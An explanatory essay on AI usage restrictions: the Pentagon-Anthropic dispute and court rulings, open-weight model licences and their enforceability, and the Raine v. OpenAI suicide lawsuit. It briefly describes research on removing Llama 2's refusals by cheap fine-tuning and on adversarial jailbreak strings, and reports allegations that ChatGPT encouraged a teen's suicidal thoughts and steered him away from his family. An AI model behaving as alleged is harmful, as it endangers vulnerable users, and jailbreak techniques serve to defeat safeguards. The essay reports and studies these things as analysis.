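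In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could be used to spy on or sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

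Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close here" on contract wording.

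### Why the Pentagon objected

The government's main argument was about who decides how the military fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company," according to Fox News. A company that sells the air force a fighter jet, for example, doesn't choose its targets. American law already limits what the military may do, and voters can replace the president, whereas Amodei was never elected.

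The Pentagon also considered the limits unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," WFMD reported. His statement doesn't explain why the Pentagon fought so hard against clauses that banned only those uses.

Somebody has to interpret the clauses. Suppose 60 drones are approaching a warship, and its commander wants a system built on Claude to fire without a person approving each shot. Shooting down unmanned drones may or may not count as lethal autonomous warfare, and the commander has only seconds to decide. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

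Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports in the court record connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. The evidence for this concern is weak, because the record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

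The Pentagon had a better technical argument. Anthropic trains its values into Claude, so a new version might refuse an order the contract allows. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. Gregory Katsas, one of the appeals court judges, worried at a hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

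All this is a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to bar a company that makes army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements, as Hegseth's announcement would have done.

### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. On weapons, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but he said the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

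Suppose a model distinguishes military from civilian vehicles correctly 99% of the time. If it classifies 5,000 vehicles in a week, it will get about 50 wrong, and some of those errors could kill people. A soldier who checks each target would catch some of the mistakes but probably not all, since soldiers can become as complacent as the clinicians who reviewed AI diagnoses.

Anthropic normally leaves business customers to judge whether output suits their purpose, but with weapons it made that decision itself. In a January email, Amodei justified this by citing Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon could argue that it should decide, as other business customers do, because it tests weapons before using them and knows much more about combat than Anthropic does.

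Amodei's main argument about surveillance was that the law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Until recently it couldn't do much with records on everyone, because people had to read them. If an analyst needed an hour to profile one person, profiling 100 million people would take 50,000 analysts one year. At ten cents per profile, a model could do the same work for $10 million. Allowing "all lawful uses" would therefore permit profiling on a scale that most legislators probably never considered when they wrote the law.

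Anthropic's limit on weapons is a judgment about current technology, because better models would weaken the argument for it. Its limit on surveillance is closer to a moral objection, since more capable models would build better profiles and make the argument for that limit stronger. The objection is narrow, however, because the limit protects only Americans and Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

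Anthropic wasn't trying to stop the Pentagon from using other companies' models. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers and offered to help it move to another one. This partly answers critics' fair objection that Congress, not Anthropic, should fix gaps in surveillance law.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

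| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
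| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another developer (Lin, 2026). In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon in public, had given it no chance to respond first, and had stretched a law about hostile saboteurs to cover a contract dispute.

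By then, the government's technical case had mostly failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this left only "trust" as a reason for singling out Anthropic.

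The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view under the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas and another judge held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. In their view, a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm, and Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse tasks. The Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic trains each of them.

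Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the label.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. If Lin is right, a developer that keeps a similar clause may be fairly safe as long as it says nothing publicly, but if the D.C. Circuit is right, keeping the clause is itself dangerous. The court's reading of "manipulate" might also apply to Anthropic's rivals, since nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision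 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, warns that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

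The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remained in force at the start of December 2026. MeriTalk described the practical effect in April, when the two courts' interim rulings had produced the same split. Contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies can still buy it.

### What the refusal cost

Scientific American reported that a senior official had told Axios the administration would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand." The Pentagon agreement itself was a small part of that penalty, worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion a year Anthropic was earning in February 2026.

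The designation threatened much more. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration.

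Anthropic forecast the billions in losses for a lawsuit in which a bigger loss helped its case. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the designation, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company. It also isn't clear what happened to the original agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told the California court that Anthropic's federal contracts hadn't yet been terminated.

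When Amodei refused, he knew about the threat of the label but could reasonably hope that a court would reject it. If he put the chance of a $3 billion loss at 20%, refusing had an expected cost of $600 million on top of the lost agreement. Even a much lower expected cost would be a lot to pay for two clauses that, according to Amodei, had not yet got in the military's way.

### What OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta accepted

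OpenAI had removed its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, it said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but claimed to have kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract wording it published limited autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't rule out a fully autonomous weapon. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

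OpenAI also kept some practical control by running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards instead of installing them on weapons. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI had just taken his customer, but he had a point about the contract. A limit that follows existing law leaves the government to interpret it, which may be why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits and not Anthropic's. Lin's finding of retaliation suggests another explanation, that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic itself than to its clauses.

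OpenAI's general rules leave it a lot of discretion. In October 2024 it published principles for national security work that commit it to democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Few defence contractors would reject these. Its November 2026 approval rule for national security and law enforcement work lets it refuse a project, but the public can't tell from the rule which projects it would refuse.

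Google has changed its position the most. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on the Pentagon's new AI platform for staff. xAI reportedly agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified work shortly before Hegseth's deadline. Meta banned military uses in its policy for its downloadable Llama models, but exempted US agencies and their contractors in November 2024. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

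### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's public usage policy didn't fully apply to the Pentagon in the first place. The policy lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with selected government customers to fit their public mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are enough to prevent harm.

In June 2024, Anthropic described some of these exceptions, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations still applied. By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for the Pentagon's partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic may not regard an authorised military hack as "malicious",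 so this wasn't necessarily a reversal. But its public policy forbids attacking a computer system without the owner's permission, and the public would have had no reason to think the US military was exempt.

There are decent reasons for such exceptions. An intelligence agency can't ask a foreign spy's permission to read his messages, and it has legal powers that a private company lacks. Publishing every term might also reveal to adversaries what the agency does. Anthropic could still publish the categories of use it allows without naming customers or operations, as it partly did in 2024.

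As long as the terms stay private, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to draft them well and the customer to obey them. The court record shows that the limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or enforce the limits technically, so it would probably have learned of a violation only if somebody told it. The clauses might still have given a military lawyer a reason to block a project, or an employee a reason to report one.

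Police and immigration agencies raise similar problems within the United States. OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. In September 2025 Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because its policy forbids domestic surveillance. The refusals annoyed the White House months before Hegseth's ultimatum.

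### Principle, reputation and staff

Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal, at least for weapons. In 1988 an American warship equipped with the Aegis air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and the companies that made the system, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court rejected their claims because of the military's immunity in combat. Anthropic would probably have had similar protection if a weapon running on Claude had killed people by mistake.

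Concern for its reputation could also explain Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic sells itself as the cautious AI company, and giving in would have damaged that image. The refusal also brought it new users, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the day after Hegseth's announcement. But Anthropic had held the same position in private emails since December 2025, before the public knew about it. A company that cared only about its image would also have had little reason to permit offensive cyber operations, since its customers, had they known, would have liked these no better than the uses Anthropic refused.

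Pressure from staff is harder to rule out, because staff can also apply it in private. AI researchers are scarce, and some have strong views on military work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over its Pentagon deal. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The statement may be sincere, but many of Anthropic's employees joined for that purpose and might have left if it had agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

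## Meta's Llama licence and other licences for downloadable models

Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic couldn't read the prompts or switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) likewise can't read the prompts of people who download the model or switch off their copies.

When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI can scan the question, block the answer and close the account. If it finds a flaw, it can replace the model for all users on the same day. A developer can't do any of this to a copy of a model running on someone else's computer. It can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it, and people who benefit from the flaw are the most likely to keep the old version.

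A downloaded model comes trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's Llama 2 on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The largest version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests, and its general performance hardly changed.

Very large models are harder to run privately. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. It can run on two linked desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Many people will instead pay a hosting company such as Together AI to run it. The hosting company can monitor and ban its customers, but Meta has to rely on it to do so.

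### The Llama 4 licence

Meta's newest Llama licence, the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), took effect on April 5, 2025. Anyone who accepts it may copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, as long as they display the words "Built with Llama".

A company needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta counts users only once, so a company that passes the threshold later can apparently keep using the model without a separate licence. Llama 2 had the same threshold in 2023, when Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. Safety is a poor explanation for the threshold, because a swindler working alone would fall below it.

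Meta provides Llama "as is", and users accept all the risks of using the model and its output. The disclaimer extends to infringement, so a business that publishes Llama output resembling somebody's novel gets none of the protection against copyright claims that OpenAI and Anthropic offer paying business customers.

Meta's Llama licence excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses, even in claims for negligence or product liability, but it sets no cap on direct losses. If faulty code from Llama cost a firm $2 million to repair, the firm could in theory claim the full amount, whereas Anthropic's cap would limit a similar claim to a year's fees. The claim against Meta would probably still fail, because the firm paid nothing for Llama and agreed to take the risk.

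Users must also indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to their use or distribution of the model. The indemnity has no cap, makes no exception for Meta's own mistakes, and applies to individuals too. A student who posts a modified Llama online could owe Meta's legal costs if a stranger uses it for fraud and the victim sues Meta. Anthropic dropped a similarly broad indemnity for its API customers by January 2024, but ConductAtlas (2026) found that Meta's was still in place on October 4, 2026.

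If a user breaks the licence, Meta may terminate it. The user must then delete the model, though Meta has no way to check. The indemnity isn't on the list of clauses that survive termination, so terminating a dangerous user's licence might weaken Meta's claim to compensation for later harm. A user who sues Meta for infringement over Llama loses the licence automatically.

### What Llama's users may not do

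Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids crime, malware, disinformation, unlicensed professional practice and the removal of safety measures. It also bans uses connected with the military, critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. Businesses must tell their users about any known dangers of their AI systems.

Anthropic, by contrast, allows Claude to control dangerous machinery on certain conditions. It can suspend a factory's access to Claude if the factory ignores them. Meta can't do this once the factory has downloaded Llama, which may be why it bans this use completely.

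Meta can make exceptions to its prohibited uses. It has exempted US agencies and their contractors from the military ban, and its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers and government bodies to write to it about other prohibited uses.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an earlier Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy. Because the researchers had already downloaded the model, Meta couldn't cut off their access as it could have if they had been using its own service.

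The policy also withholds Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so a startup in Berlin can't build on either, although its employees may use an American product built on them. The models are no more dangerous in Europe than elsewhere, so Meta was probably avoiding European regulation. It had blamed Europe's unpredictable rules for a similar decision in 2024.

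### Meta's newer models

Meta no longer uses the Llama licence for its new models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta returned to open weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rules about use.

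Muse Spark Open has a new licence, the Muse Model License, which resembles Llama's. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that it requires a label on products and forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. The new licence replaces Llama's user threshold with a revenue threshold, but accounts of it differ. According to Riley, companies selling the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement with Meta once they pass $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives the threshold as $20 million a month across the whole business. A hosting company that earns $5 million a month would need an agreement by Riley's account but not by Lambert's.

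Lambert also reports that the conditions extend to the model's output, which leaves it unclear whether people can safely train other models on that output. But he expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. In his experience, "almost no one complies" with labelling rules like this one.

Meta gives away its small model almost unconditionally, attaches conditions to a stronger one, and doesn't release its strongest, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as reasons for withholding Muse Wonder. A developer worried about misuse would release its models this way, but so would one that wants to charge for its best product. The revenue threshold fits the commercial explanation better, since a host's income has little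 to do with how dangerous its customers are.

### Licences with and without rules about use

Developers choose a licence for each release, so a company's next model may come with different terms. The table lists the licences of some well-known models from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Released | Licence | Rules about use | Other notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | Yes | 700-million-user threshold; label; indemnity |
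| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Meta's own | Yes | Revenue threshold; label |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | Google's own | Yes | Google may restrict use "remotely or otherwise" |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | Modified MIT | None | Label above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | None | None |
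| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | A separate policy requires users to obey the law | None |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are software licences much older than today's AI models. Both let people use a model for almost anything, provided they keep the licence text and notices when they pass it on. Both also exclude all warranties and liability for damages, including direct losses, which Meta's licence does not exclude. Neither requires the broad indemnity that Meta's licence does, although under Apache 2.0 a business that gives its customers a warranty must indemnify the developer against claims over that warranty.

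OpenAI's usage policies for ChatGPT and the API forbid some legal uses, such as political campaigning, but people who download gpt-oss only have to obey the law. OpenAI may have decided that rules it can't enforce aren't worth writing. If so, some of the bans for ChatGPT and the API probably depend on whether OpenAI can enforce them as well as on how harmful it thinks the uses are.

DeepSeek banned military use in its own model licence before it switched to MIT terms, and Google dropped its list of prohibited uses with Gemma 4. Competition for software developers is a likely reason. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed Glimmer's "clean" licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones. If a company drops its restrictions to attract more users, it probably didn't expect those restrictions to prevent much harm.

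Kimi's label rule has caused one public argument. In March 2026 a programmer discovered that the company behind the coding tool Cursor had built its new model on Kimi K2.5 without saying so. Moonshot's staff at first complained, but Moonshot then said that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with a hosting company. Such arrangements may become more common. Lambert reports that other prominent developers have also set revenue thresholds to get a share of what hosts earn.

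### Whether a developer could enforce its licence

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley doubt that American courts would enforce most of these restrictions. Their argument begins with copyright. A software licence normally works because copying a program without permission is illegal, so its author can attach conditions to that permission. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about a free program that controls model railways.

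A licence for a model's weights may have no copyright to rely on. American copyright protects only works with a human author. Engineers choose the training data and settings, but a computer calculates the weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers that no person selected. The effort and expense of training don't create a copyright, because the Supreme Court rejected that basis in a 1991 case about telephone directories. A model's output has a similar problem, since the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without a human author.

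The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but only against people who had accepted the contract. The software company Unsloth offers a converted copy of Muse Spark Open, and Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* names the licence and gives a one-line command for downloading and running the model. Someone who copies the command from a friend might never see the licence, so they may not be bound by it as a contract, although copyright would still bind them.

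Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law can also override a contract claim that in effect recreates copyright. Henderson and Lemley point out that this can happen even when the material has no copyright, as with facts. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which they cite, a federal judge relied partly on preemption in dismissing X's claims against a company that had copied public posts.

A developer's best reply is probably to cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Matthew Zeidenberg bought telephone listings on a CD-ROM and put them online, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use. The listings had no copyright, but a federal appeals court enforced the licence as an ordinary contract. Other courts have been less willing to do this, so the result could depend on where the developer sues. A developer could also argue that its choices of data and training methods involve enough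 human creativity for a limited copyright.

Even if the developer won, it might not recover much. Suppose a spammer uses Llama to write a million emails. The spam harms its recipients but costs Meta almost nothing, so Meta would have trouble proving damages, though it could ask for a court order to stop the spammer. Meta could calculate its loss much more easily if a large hosting company failed to pay for a commercial licence. But Henderson and Lemley think courts are even less likely to enforce clauses restricting competition than clauses against harmful use.

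Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024 that companies hadn't yet tried to enforce such restrictions in court. But Meta had relied on copyright outside court. After the first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice demanding that it remove a program for downloading the weights. The model kept spreading through other sites. Lambert still describes the Muse licence as "unproven in court".

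A licence can influence people without a lawsuit, because a bank will probably comply with a clause that might be enforceable. But the companies that read licences carefully are mostly not the ones developers need to worry about. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, since private restrictions can also discourage research and competition.

If a downloader never entered into a binding contract, Meta may be unable to enforce its restrictions. The indemnity would also fail, and the disclaimer would be harder to rely on.

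### What a release shows about risk

When other people would bear most of the harm from a model, a developer's decision to publish the weights is only weak evidence that it was confident the model was safe, even though the decision can't be undone. If a release had a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $10 million. A developer that expected to pay 1% of it would count only $100,000, which a small commercial benefit could outweigh. People who never accepted the licence can still sue, as can some users under product liability law, but they may struggle to prove which model caused the harm because the developer has no record of conversations with downloaded copies.

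A developer's tests before release are better evidence. In 2025 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI took seriously its loss of control over a model once people can download it, though the test couldn't rule out that somebody might later invent a better way to retrain it.

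Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model would run without the safeguards in Meta's own services. The company also reported that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. Lambert quotes the model card (a description of the model for its users), in which Meta recommends "additional guardrails suited to the specific use case". Meta apparently doesn't think the training is enough by itself, but it leaves any further safeguards to deployers.

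Meta also says that open releases help safety work advance across the field. There is good evidence that outsiders find faults by studying open models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers had never seen. They warned OpenAI and other developers before publishing, but a criminal could have made the same discovery and kept it secret.

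Faults in a downloadable model are harder to fix than to find. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can often correct it by changing a few lines, and most users will install the update. Repairing a model may require retraining, and a criminal has no reason to install the repaired version. Openness therefore helps more with accidental failures, which users want to fix, than with deliberate misuse. It also lets a hospital keep patient records on its own computers and test a model that won't change without warning.

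Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open model by how much it adds to the risk from existing models and tools. By this standard Muse Spark Open may add little, since Lambert ranks it behind the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Meta's licence also forbids people to use Muse for weapons, but they can download another model whose licence has no such rule.

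This argument is weak because every developer can make it. If five companies each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully claim to have added little risk, even if the fifth model is far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

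## Raine v. OpenAI: whether the terms hold when someone is harmed

OpenAI's American terms cap what it owes a ChatGPT user at $100 or a year's fees, and the cap makes no exception for injury or death. The best-known case that could test those terms concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, in the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. (People in the United States who are thinking about suicide can call or text 988.)

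### What the parents allege

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, says that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant, spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in. By the lawyers' count, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

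The complaint is mainly about ChatGPT's design. The parents allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, that OpenAI told it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations, and that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They argue that refusal was a practical alternative, because ChatGPT still refused some requests for copyrighted material.

Four of the parents' seven claims allege defective design and failure to warn, under both product liability and negligence. The parents bring these claims in Adam's place. They also sue for wrongful death, which compensates a family for its own loss. The difference matters because Adam accepted OpenAI's terms for his account, and his parents didn't accept them for him.

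### OpenAI's answer

In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI cited its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent and prohibit anyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, according to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Users also agree not to rely on output as their only source of facts.

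OpenAI also made arguments that don't depend on a contract. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had found information elsewhere, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and needed more context.

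Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", PC Gamer reported.

The term about relying on output fits this case badly. It protects OpenAI when ChatGPT gets a fact wrong, but the Raines' main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged their son and kept him talking.

The ban on self-harm is more relevant, but it could hurt OpenAI as well as help it. Under California law, misuse is a full defence to a product liability claim only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen this use, since it had banned the use by name and built software to detect it. A ban is unlikely to influence someone in a crisis, so its main value to OpenAI is in court.

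### The position in December 2026

On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' lawsuit with similar suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

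The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that one of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon. OpenAI's American terms, including their choice of California law, also apply in Lebanon.

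The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet on whether the terms protect OpenAI, so any prediction has to rely on older cases about other products.

### Whether the terms bind a 16-year-old

In California, a minor can make most contracts and cancel them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel them. The Raines can therefore probably cancel whatever Adam agreed to. In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), a California appeals court let a child who had played an online game avoid the game company's arbitration clause by cancelling the agreement.

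OpenAI's argument about Adam's age weakens its own contract. California courts have held children to some contracts that a parent signed for them. But if OpenAI is right that Adam had no parental consent, no parent agreed to the terms on his behalf. The age rule was already in OpenAI's terms dated December 11, 2024, four months before he died. The Raines allege that OpenAI did no meaningful age checks, so in practice the rule depended on teenagers obeying it.

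OpenAI could argue that a minor can't keep a contract's benefits and reject its burdens. In *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), a federal court in Illinois used this reasoning to hold teenagers to the choice of court in Facebook's terms. Those teenagers were still using Facebook when they sued, so the case is a poor match for a claim by a dead user's parents.

Cancelling the contract would remove the liability cap, the "sole risk" clause and the arbitration clause, but OpenAI could still argue misuse. California reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault, even in product liability cases. If a jury awarded a user $5 million and put 20% of the fault on him, OpenAI would owe $4 million. With the cap, the limit for Adam would be about $160, even if he had paid for his $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus subscription from September 2024 until his death.

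### Adults who accepted the terms

An adult user can't cancel the contract because of age, so a court would have to decide whether the clauses are valid.

California's rule against excusing fraud and wilful injury, which could also limit Anthropic's cap for businesses, applies to consumers too. The state's Supreme Court set a similar limit in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability, but the court held that the release couldn't cover gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. An adult who could prove that OpenAI knowingly dropped an important safeguard might use this rule to recover more than the cap allows.

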